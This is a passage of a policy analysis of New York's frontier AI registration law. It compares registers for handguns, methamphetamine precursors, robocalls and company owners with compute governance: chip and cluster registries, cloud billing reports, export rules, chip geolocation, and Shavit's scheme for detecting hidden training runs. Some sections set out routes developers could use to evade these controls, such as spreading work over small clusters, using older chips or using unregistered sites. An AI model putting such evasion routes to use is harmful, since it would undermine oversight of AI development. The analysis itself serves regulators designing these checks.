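New York's reporting won't supply that total automatically. Starting in 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised totals of the safety incidents it has reviewed. The Act doesn't require it to estimate how many companies failed to register, but DIGIT may add any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could include such an estimate.

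### Questions for any proposal

Someone assessing a new registration law can start with six questions:

1. **Definition.** Can a company tell from facts it already has whether it must register, and could an outsider check its answer?
2. **Detection.** What would lead an official to a company that hasn't registered, and how often would that happen?
3. **Jurisdiction.** How much of the harm comes from people who live, sell or buy their supplies where officials can reach them?
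4. **Staff.** How many employees will search for missing companies instead of processing the forms of those that filed?
5. **Sanction.** Does the penalty, multiplied by a realistic chance of getting caught, exceed the gain from evasion?
6. **Cost.** What do honest registrants pay, and would the same money prevent more harm if the state spent it elsewhere?

New York's answers are weakest on detection and staff. WRFA reported in September that more full-time employees would join DIGIT in the following weeks and months, but the state hasn't said how many will look for unregistered developers. The state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.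 This should improve scrutiny of registered developers, but reviewing their documents won't bring in unregistered ones.

### Regulating a mixed population

The question about sanctions has no single answer if the same law covers conscientious companies, careless ones and deliberate evaders. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators who punish every breach antagonize companies that would have cooperated, while regulators who only persuade let calculating companies exploit them. Since regulators often can't tell in advance which kind of company they are dealing with, they should start with persuasion and choose the next step based on the company's response.

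One model arranges the available measures as a pyramid. Advice and persuasion form the wide base, where most cases end. Above them come warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, with suspension or revocation of a licence at the top. The regulator moves up when a company resists and back down when it starts to comply. This approach saves money because a letter is enough for most careless companies, which leaves investigators free to pursue the others. But the gentle measures depend on the severe ones, since a company has little reason to heed a warning if it knows that nothing worse can follow.

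The EU's powers over large models roughly form a pyramid of escalating measures. Before requesting a measure under Article 93, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If the dialogue fails, the Commission can request withdrawal of the model and fine a provider that ignores the request. New York has far fewer steps for failure to register. DIGIT can send a reminder and then fine the company $1,000 a day, but it can't revoke a registration the company never had.

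Responsive regulation assumes that the regulator can identify and contact a company and will deal with it again. Both assumptions hold for a careless developer with an office in Manhattan, but the regulator can't contact an evader nobody has found. A better enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to penalties, would therefore increase the benefit from companies the state can already identify without making it more likely to find the others.

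## What registers for guns, chemicals, phone calls and companies show

Regulators who can't find the people missing from a register can sometimes cut off something those people need. American states have tried this with handguns, and the federal government with the ingredients of methamphetamine. In both cases, many offenders depended on a supplier with a business to protect. Other registers rely on wrongdoers to register themselves, or cover organisations the state could already find. The evidence is best for methamphetamine, because the government closed two large suppliers at a known time and researchers could track prices, hospital admissions and arrests afterwards.

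### Handgun permits

A permit-to-purchase law requires handgun buyers to get a permit from the authorities first, and forbids sellers to supply anyone without one. This is licensing, since the authorities can refuse. A man with a violent record can easily skip the application, but he then needs a seller willing to break the law, a friend with a clean record who will buy for him, or a gun to steal.

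Researchers can't assign gun laws at random, so they compare a state that changed its law with states that didn't. The simplest method is difference-in-differences. Suppose firearm homicides in one state fall from 5 to 3 per 100,000 people after it introduces permits, while in similar states they fall from 5 to 4. The first state's rate fell by 2, but it would probably have fallen by 1 anyway, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 1 per 100,000.

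A synthetic control is a more elaborate version. Researchers compare the state with a weighted average of other states, choosing the weights so that the average matches the state as closely as possible before the law changed. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterwards. To judge whether chance could have produced that difference, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison state as though it had passed the law.

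Connecticut introduced handgun permits in 1995. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of synthetic control research, describes a study that compared Connecticut with 39 states without related laws from 1984 to 2005. The study linked the permit law to a 40 percent reduction in firearm homicides. If the gap between actual and predicted firearm homicides was larger in Connecticut than in any of the other 39 states, a result like that would occur by chance about once in 40 tries.

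The 40 percent figure is uncertain, however, because the size of the estimate depends on the method. A difference-in-differences analysis of the same law found a smaller reduction. According to the review, the study didn't specify how it chose the characteristics on which it matched the states. Results from one state also may not hold in another. In the same review, laws that let police seize guns were associated with fewer firearm homicides in Connecticut and more in Indiana.

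Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007, which provides a test in the other direction. If permits keep guns away from people who would misuse them, gun deaths should rise after repeal. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws*, which grades the research for local officials, concludes that repeal may increase firearm suicides and homicides.

*Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult Suicides by Firearms* illustrates how hard it is to build a good comparison for a state. The study used 11 of 13 available states to build versions of a synthetic Missouri, which followed the real state's earlier trends in firearm suicide fairly closely. Among young adults, though, Missouri's rate of suicide by other means was already above the synthetic rate in 2006, the year before the repeal, so the repeal can't explain that gap. Either something else was raising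 suicides in that age group or the synthetic Missouri was a poor match, and both possibilities make the later comparison less reliable. Suicide is also an indirect test of whether permit laws reach people who try to evade them, since a person in crisis may qualify for a permit and be saved by the wait.

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* covers more states. It compared changes within each state over time and found that permit laws were associated with lower firearm homicide rates, but it does not present this as a causal effect. States where firearm homicides are already low or falling may be the most likely to pass permit laws, and then the low rates would explain the laws. A synthetic control handles this problem better because the twin must follow the same earlier trend as the real state, but it relies on very few cases.

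The shortage of cases limits all of this research. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* examines the years from 2000 to 2016, when Missouri repealed its law, Michigan dropped the requirement for purchases from licensed dealers, and Maryland adopted a permit law. Only nine states that had kept their laws throughout qualified as a comparison for the two repeals. Maryland's law had been in force for three years when the data ended.

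Reviewers disagree about how strong this evidence is. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, assessed 18 types of gun policy in the fifth edition of its *Science of Gun Policy*, drawing on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. It reports "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce total and firearm homicides. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND still grades the evidence as "limited evidence", below "moderate" and "supportive", its highest grade. County Health Rankings calls the evidence "strong". RAND's caution seems better founded, because there are few changes in the law to study and reverse causation is hard to rule out.

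If permits save lives, some of the benefit may come from delaying angry buyers who would have passed a background check, rather than from stopping evaders. Napoletano reports that RAND found moderate evidence that background checks by licensed dealers reduce firearm homicides, and that extending the checks to private sales reduces total homicides. Those checks work through the seller, so the findings are fairly direct support for the idea that sellers can keep guns from people who shouldn't have them. But RAND also found moderate evidence that waiting periods, which delay sales without blocking any buyer, reduce total homicides. Comparisons of death rates between states can't distinguish deaths prevented by delay from deaths prevented because a criminal couldn't find a seller.

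### The closure of two chemical suppliers

Methamphetamine producers have long relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in ordinary medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that making the drug is relatively simple, but making these ingredients takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. A small illegal laboratory therefore has to get them, directly or through others, from a legitimate manufacturer.

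A federal law of 1993 tightened control over chemical distributors. It ended an exemption from record-keeping and reporting for distributors of ephedrine products. It also let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) refuse or revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients methamphetamine producers were using.

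*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reports that after the closures, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, and admissions for treatment by 35 percent. Use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55 percent, and felony arrests for methamphetamine fell by half. The producers were already criminals and had no intention of registering, but the closures disrupted their business because they needed a registered distributor.

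The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. The closures improved public health for a while, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially at any point.

Their conclusion, which Marginal Revolution's *The War on Drugs* (2009) quotes, credits the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market". They expected it to be harder to repeat with cocaine and heroin, whose sources of supply are less centralised. A simple formula explains why concentration matters so much:

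initial loss of supply = share closed − (share still open × extra output the others can quickly add)

Suppose two suppliers provide half of an ingredient and the rest of the industry can quickly raise its output by 20 percent. Closing the two removes 50 percent of supply and the others make up 10 percentage points, leaving a 40 percent shortfall. If ten equal suppliers share the market instead, closing two removes 20 percent and the other eight make up 16 points, leaving a 4 percent shortfall that buyers might hardly notice. To replace all the lost supply, the remaining suppliers would have to double their output in the first market but raise it by only a quarter in the second.

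The 1995 evidence is limited because it comes from a single event that affected the whole country. Researchers could compare the months before and after, but they had no unaffected part of the country to use as a comparison. Dobkin and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2009 paper, make this criticism themselves. They add that if the drug market or national policy later changed in other ways, a simple time series offers limited insight into how long the effect lasted.

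### What other measures of drug use showed

Cunningham and Liu found that methamphetamine-related hospital admissions fell sharply in three western states after new chemical controls in 1989, 1995 and 1997. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, checked this finding against other records, and the table gives some of their comparisons. The emergency figures are national counts of visits in which staff recorded the drug, and the death figures count its appearance in medical examiners' reports in six cities.

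| Change after the new controls | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine hospital admissions, western states | −35% (California only) | −48% to −71% | −38% to −61% |
| Emergency visits, methamphetamine | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| Emergency visits, other illegal drugs | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Deaths involving methamphetamine | +9% | −4% | −23% |
| Deaths involving cocaine or heroin | −26% | 0% | −3% |

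The 1989 result looks doubtful. Emergency visits for other drugs also fell, at a time when the American and Colombian governments were attacking the cocaine trade. Whatever reduced visits for heroin and marijuana may also have reduced visits for methamphetamine. Deaths involving methamphetamine rose. In 1995 emergency visits for methamphetamine fell by almost a third while those for other drugs rose slightly, as one would expect if the cause was specific to methamphetamine, but deaths hardly changed.

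Arrest records also support the 1995 result. Among men arrested in San Diego, the share testing positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996. But a national survey showed no drop in the number of people trying the drug for the first time. The price series that Reuter and Caulkins used shows no increase in 1995, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia reported six years later, from their own analysis, that the price had tripled. A spike lasting less than four months might not stand out in a noisy quarterly series, but the disagreement is large enough that the price figure deserves less weight than the fall in hospital cases, which is better supported.

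Reuter and Caulkins also object that researchers measure the peak effect when they should measure the total effect over time. If hospital admissions fell by 50 percent at once and then climbed back to normal in a straight line over 18 months (rounded figures based on the 1995 closures), the average reduction would be 25 percent, and the total reduction would equal 4.5 months of normal admissions. Assuming that the full effect lasted all 18 months would give 9 months.

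Meanwhile, the burden may last as long as the law does. Distributors keep records, officials read some of them, and patients have fewer medicines to choose from. If drug producers adapt within two years and the paperwork never ends, a rule that was worthwhile at first can come to do more harm than good. In 2003 nobody had calculated the net effect. In 2009 Marginal Revolution judged informally that Americans had got "not much" in return for their loss of liberty.

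### How producers got round the rules

American laws on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine repeatedly left some products unregulated. A 1988 law regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not as finished products, so producers turned to tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets sold over the counter. A 1996 law tightened controls on sales of products containing more than 24 grams of the ingredients but exempted blister packs. Congress lowered the limit to 9 grams in 2000 but kept the exemption. According to Dobkin and colleagues, each law led producers to switch to whatever source was still unregulated, and they ended up using ordinary cold medicine.

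Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states responded by restricting sales of these medicines. Most limited how much a customer could buy and required shops to keep the packets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and to check identification. Twenty-four made shops keep a logbook to stop customers getting round the limit by buying repeatedly. Because the states acted on different dates, Dobkin and colleagues could compare each with those that hadn't yet acted, which is a stronger design than the 1995 studies had.

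They found that the restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent but, because most of these were small, estimated that domestic production fell by only about 25 percent. People apparently went on using as much of the drug as before. Adjusted for purity, its price didn't rise, and neither workplace drug tests nor hospital tests showed a significant change. Arrests for possession and sale didn't fall. The DEA had evidence that imports from Mexico increased at about the same time.

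The small producers therefore did need something from a law-abiding shop, and many stopped when they couldn't get it. But their customers got methamphetamine from someone else, which is a serious limit on any strategy that works through suppliers. Fewer laboratories meant fewer toxic by-products, which Dobkin and colleagues count as a success in itself, but cutting off small producers did not serve a state that wanted to reduce drug use.

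The study is limited because officials can count only the laboratories they discover, and the workplace test data end in April 2006, too soon to follow the states that acted later for a full year. Employees and hospital patients may also differ from other users. Still, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar conclusion about a stricter law that made these medicines prescription-only. Using a synthetic control, they found no evidence that the law affected methamphetamine prices. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but that production may shift out of the state.

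Most methamphetamine in the Czech Republic came from small producers when the government tightened its controls on medicines, and the suppliers who filled the gap may have been worse. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found a growing role for organised crime and foreign groups, and no clear improvement in arrests or non-fatal poisonings. The study compares periods before and after the change within one country, so other causes are possible. A similar pattern is plausible wherever a rule stops amateurs more easily than professionals.

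### Why most chemical controls failed

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews 26 studies published between 2003 and 2023. The studies assessed 37 measures, mostly in the United States and mostly aimed at methamphetamine. Fourteen of the 37 were effective.

The successes included a doubling of a drug's price, a 40 percent drop in heroin purity after the law that took effect in 1989, and a 43 percent drop in the number of people who had used a drug in the past month. Some effects lasted for months and others for up to seven years, so a quick recovery like the one after 1995 isn't inevitable. Dobkin and Nicosia had expected heroin to be a harder target than methamphetamine, but heroin producers also need industrial chemicals, which the state may be able to control even if it can't control the poppies.

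Giommoni and colleagues attribute the failures to three problems. Some rules covered chemicals that producers weren't using, others affected only small operations, and in the remaining cases suppliers found new sources or routes. All three are problems with the choice of target, and a regulator could have found the first beforehand by checking what producers bought.

The figure of 14 out of 37 is a poor estimate of the odds that the next rule will work, because 25 of the measures dealt with retail sales, where most buyers have colds. Ten dealt with wholesalers, and in the other two the police closed companies. A new rule aimed at a handful of wholesalers may resemble the 1995 closures more than a pharmacy logbook. The evidence is also uneven. Of the 26 studies, 24 compare trends before and after a change, and in seven the reviewers saw a high risk that an unrelated event had affected the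 outcome.

### Phone calls and company owners

The US Do Not Call Registry lists the phone numbers of people who don't want sales calls, and telemarketers must not call them. A legitimate company has an address and assets, so it has good reason to check the list. A fraudster can call a listed number as easily as any other, because he needs nothing from the registry or from anyone who obeys it.

A fraudster does need a phone company to carry his calls, and the FCC later created a register in which those companies enrol, the Robocall Mitigation Database. It can hinder him only if other carriers refuse traffic from carriers that aren't properly registered, and if a carrier that makes its money from fraudulent calls can't return under a new name. This argument is based on the design of the two registers, not on evidence of how many fraudulent calls either has prevented.

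Registers of company owners have a similar weakness. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to name their own owners, so a criminal who set up a company to hide money had to report himself, lie or stay silent. In 2025 the government narrowed the requirement to fewer companies. A bank or an agent who forms companies for clients could do more to stop him, but only by asking for documents and turning away customers who won't produce them. An agent who accepts whatever the client writes on a form doesn't make the register more reliable. Test purchases are a good way to find out how many agents do this.

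### Organisations that officials can already find

Almost 55 percent of the clinical trials in a sample that Guha and colleagues cite broke the reporting rules, even though nobody running them was in hiding. Organisations that run trials have to recruit patients and work with doctors, so officials can usually work out whom to ask for a missing report. The rules failed because officials were reluctant to punish anyone. The figure measures compliance rather than harm, and some of the breaches may have been no worse than a late report. But a missing result can mislead a doctor whatever the reason it is missing.

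Hedge funds responded better to registration. Colleen Honigsberg, a Stanford law professor who also co-wrote Guha and colleagues, found that the funds misreported less after they had to register. Because this finding compares behavior over time, it could partly reflect investors becoming more demanding in the same period. It still suggests that registration can change how a known company behaves, even if it catches no one who was hiding.

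The contrast with clinical trials is hard to explain from two cases. One plausible reason is that fund managers expect a financial regulator to read their filings and act on them, whereas the organisations running trials had learned that nothing would happen if they didn't comply. If that is right, the first few companies that file late in New York will influence how the others behave, because the others will see whether DIGIT fines late filers.

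Guha and colleagues recommend that rules have "compliance built in", an idea from Cynthia Giles, who writes about environmental regulation. The clinical trials register lacked this, because an organisation could run its trial, skip the report and carry on. A handgun permit partly has it, because an honest dealer won't complete the sale until the buyer has complied.

### When there are few actors and the equipment is costly

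Together these cases support the fairly narrow claim that a register can constrain people who will never sign it, provided those people need a scarce product from a few suppliers and the state is willing to put a dishonest supplier out of business. The 1995 closures are the best evidence for this, and their effects lasted between a few months and a year and a half. The handgun studies also support it, but with less certainty.

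Like methamphetamine producers, people who train very large AI models can't make the main input themselves. Advanced chips come from even more specialised factories than ephedrine does. In the formula above, the chip market is therefore much closer to two dominant suppliers than to ten equal ones, so a buyer refused by one of them would find it hard to get the chips elsewhere.

Checking customers should also be easier. A pharmacist serves hundreds of people with colds for every methamphetamine producer and can't investigate each of them over a cheap packet of tablets. A company that sells or rents equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars has few customers that large and already has commercial reasons to find out who they are. An extra day of checks would add little to the cost of such a deal.

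Unlike ephedrine, however, chips last. A methamphetamine producer uses up ingredients with every batch, so closing a supplier affects him almost immediately. A gun or a chip keeps working for years after the sale, and a rule about new purchases doesn't affect those already in private hands. Napoletano reports from RAND's review that banning people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns reduces killings of partners, and that the evidence is stronger where the law also makes them surrender the guns they already own. Rented computing power is more like ephedrine, because the owner of the data centre can stop supplying it during a training run.

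Drug producers bought whatever the law had left out, such as blister packs, and Congress took years to close each gap. A register of large computing clusters would similarly give an evader a reason to use several small ones, or an older type of chip that the rule didn't mention. The drug studies can't show how well that would work, because it depends on engineering. But they suggest that a regulator should expect such attempts and be able to change the list of covered products quickly, without waiting for a new statute.

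Displacement is probably the largest obstacle to applying the 1995 result to AI. American drug users could use drugs made in Mexico, but traffickers had to smuggle in every shipment, and a model takes far less effort to move. Once a developer abroad has released an open-weight model, cutting off a would-be developer in New York protects people only from what he alone would have built.

A short delay might still be worth more for AI than it was for methamphetamine. Once the drug market had recovered in 1996, hospitals were almost back where they had started. Kapoor and Narayanan see a delay as time to prepare. That preparation can have a more lasting effect, because a software flaw that someone repairs during the delay stays repaired when the dangerous model appears.

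## Whether registering computing power would expose a hidden training run

A company that wants to train a very large model in secret can ignore New York's register, but it still needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and as much electricity as a small city uses. It has to get most of this from other companies. If the law made those companies register the equipment and report who uses it, officials could learn about the project without the developer's help. Congress did something similar in 1968, when it moved the duty to register machine guns from their owners to makers and sellers.

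### How much equipment a large run needs

The number of chips depends on the size of the run, the speed of each chip and the time available:

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, a chip built for data centres, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40 percent of that speed and trains for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in New York and California, then needs

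10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 32,500 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run needs about 45 megawatts, roughly the average power use of 38,000 American homes.

| Size of run | H100 chips for 90 days | Chip-hours | Power | Electricity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 3,250 | 7 million | 4.5 megawatts | 10 gigawatt-hours |
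| 10^26 FLOP (New York and California) | 32,500 | 70 million | 45 megawatts | 98 gigawatt-hours |

The number of chips needed depends on how fast they are and how long the developer is willing to wait. Chips three times as fast would cut the 32,500 to about 11,000, and doubling the time would halve the number needed. A register should therefore record computing power as well as the number of chips, or it will go out of date whenever a faster chip is released.

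Chips are well suited to registration because few companies can make them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling computing power, from those a government could use now to those that are only ideas. He notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. Taiwan's TSMC dominated production of the most advanced ones, and only Samsung and Intel also made them. Chips are also easier to trace than algorithms or training data, which can cross a border as files, because a delivery of 32,500 chips leaves a record in invoices and customs forms and has a physical address.

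### Registering chips and clusters

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. Ansari compares this to how nuclear inspectors account for uranium. He thinks it would take engineering work but no fundamental research, although some methods of giving chips unforgeable identities need more study.

The United States has no such registry, but it has started to collect some of the information. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, companies that send advanced chips to US-headquartered customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must file monthly reports to avoid applying for a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports cover the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the computing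 power. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

With a full registry, officials could compare the chips that makers have sold with the chips that owners declare:

missing chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips destroyed

Suppose makers have sold 1 million H100s, owners declare 950,000, and records show that 15,000 have been scrapped. The remaining 35,000 are unaccounted for and would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but they might also be in warehouses, or the gap might come from hundreds of small bookkeeping errors. The gap is 3.5 percent of sales, but if makers had sold 5 million chips, the same gap would be 0.7 percent. The accounts therefore have to become more accurate as the number of chips grows, and officials would need to visit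 some owners to check that they have the chips they declared.

Chips sold before the registry began are harder to deal with. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, points out that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. Shavit treats these untracked chips as setting a minimum size below which officials can't reliably detect a training run. The old chips would matter less as newer ones improved, but they would still matter for years.

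A cluster registry records large groups of connected chips instead of individual ones, so it has far fewer entries. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required owners to report clusters that had fast connections between machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold would take about 101,000 H100s at the peak speed used above. The 32,500-chip cluster in the example is less than a third of that size, so a company that hid its training run from the government could also have lawfully left the cluster unreported.

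Officials should set the threshold for clusters according to the longest run they want to catch. A cluster of about 8,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in a year under the same assumptions, so a register starting at that size would cover any single cluster able to finish such a run within a year. For 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be about 800 H100s. Such a register would also narrow the search for unregistered sites.

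### What cloud providers could report

A developer can also rent chips over the internet from a cloud provider. For billing, providers already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Ansari thinks these records could be used for monitoring now. Providers can also suspend a customer's account, and often do for other reasons.

In one proposal he describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, a warning at 10 percent would come after about 7 million chip-hours. In the 90-day example, that would be the ninth day, leaving officials almost twelve weeks to ask questions. The provider wouldn't have to read the customer's code or data.

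If cloud providers checked identities as banks do, officials would know who is behind an account. A provider could ask a company to name its owners and senior staff and to state the purpose of the work. But each provider knows only about its own customers, so someone has to combine the providers' records to see all of a customer's activity. A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to report it, so the state needs the chip and cluster registers for that case.

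### The American rule on remote access

The US government has recently imposed customer checks of this kind, though for a different purpose. It restricts sales of the best American AI chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

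The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, responded with the November rule, which took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

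Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre serves such customers, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that it does, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre won't or can't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping anything. The duty continues after delivery, so a data centre that later starts serving a restricted customer above the limit needs a licence. Those that already did so when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

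The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, the figure The Vanguard USA takes from TechCrunch. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need almost eleven years to complete 10^26 FLOP. Even allowing for faster chips, the rule should apply well before a customer has enough computing power for a run of that size. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a tenth as long, so the margin is smaller.

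However, the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered and does not require anyone to report a large training run as such. If an American start-up secretly trained a model above New York's threshold in a rented data centre in Ohio, the November rule would not require the landlord to tell anyone. The rule requires more checking of a Chinese company in Malaysia than of the kind of evader that critics of New York's register worry about.

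Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised companies that selling computing capacity was outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over such services, which suggests that it doubted it already had that power. The House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill on the subject, but the Senate is still considering its own proposals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS now maintains that an October 2023 rule had already banned the practice, and a data centre that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably object.

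Two other measures from 2026 are narrower. In January BIS made some chip licences for China conditional on the recipient running "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). This relies on a Chinese recipient to enforce an American rule. In June two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, most reports would come from careful providers, and an evader would look for a careless one.

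### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where a chip should be. To check where it actually is, a trusted computer at a known location can send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves less, because a poor connection could also cause it. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such computers could serve the whole system for less than $1 million over several years. He thinks the software version is feasible in the near term, but one that could resist determined tampering needs more research.

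The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). On 3 December the last committee chair whose consent it needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

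The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. In November Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since he wants the bill to pass and the association's members would bear the cost. The method relies on simple physics and on security features the H100 already has, so "infeasible" is hard to believe for a basic version.

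The Commerce Department might not choose that method. The version that a House committee approved in March would let the department accept periodic inspections instead, and give it up to a year after enactment to impose any requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspections need to be random or at very short notice to be worth much. Nuclear inspectors work on the same principle, and the department could adopt it without new legislation.

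A larger gap for finding hidden training runs is that the bill applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it wouldn't track a chip that stays in the United States. Even for the chips it covers, location doesn't show what they are computing.

### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been doing without making the developer hand over its model. A government could use it on companies at home, or two governments on each other. It works in five steps:

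1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The weights change throughout training, so a snapshot works as a fingerprint of a particular moment in a particular run.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, which includes the training data, the settings and copies of the model at intermediate stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect the snapshots, in the form of short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents.
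4. For each snapshot, the developer produces the matching transcript. The two sides repeat part of the training on a computer that both trust, to confirm that it would have produced that snapshot.
5. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that the developer can't keep some of them out of the sample.

A snapshot with no matching transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. If a transcript matches, inspectors can work out how much computation the run used and whether it broke a rule about the data or the method.

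The sample can be small if the hidden run is large. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly used 32,500 of them for one run, and each of those kept a snapshot. A random check of 10 chips would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the run used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance. But if the company keeps the chips it used for the run in a building that officials don't know about, no sample of the declared chips will include them, which is why the scheme needs the registry in the last step.

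Shavit assumes an opponent that would like to break the rule, but only if it can still appear compliant. Most large companies fit that description. Someone who doesn't care about appearances can refuse the inspection, though officials would then know where to look. The scheme also can't recall a model once someone has copied its weights, and it doesn't cover small training runs or personal computers.

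Nobody has used the scheme in practice. Shavit presented it as an outline with unsolved problems, and Ansari still classes this kind of proof as needing research. Researchers have not yet found a way to check transcripts that is both efficient and provably secure.

Later proposals would rely more on the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that observes what goes in and out. This processor could certify that a model took less than a given amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. They are confident that some version is possible, but concede that early ones may have to be less secure. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware to count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four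 years for enough of the new chips to enter use. On that estimate, inspectors could not rely on the hardware for at least five and a half years.

How secure the hardware must be depends on who is hiding the training run. Ansari thinks the protections on existing high-end chips are enough, in principle, against a company that wants to avoid paperwork. A government with its own laboratories could defeat them on individual chips, so for governments he would settle for hardware that lets inspectors detect tampering afterwards.

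The next table shows the position in early December 2026. Its last column covers a developer who trains in the United States and tells nobody, a case New York's register would miss.

| Control | Status | Would it expose an undeclared run in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Exist for commercial reasons | Only if a law made providers report large users |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | In force for customers tied to Macau or 22 embargoed countries | Only if the developer has such ties |
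| Register of large clusters | Federal duty ended in January 2025 | Yes, if the owner registers and the threshold is low enough |
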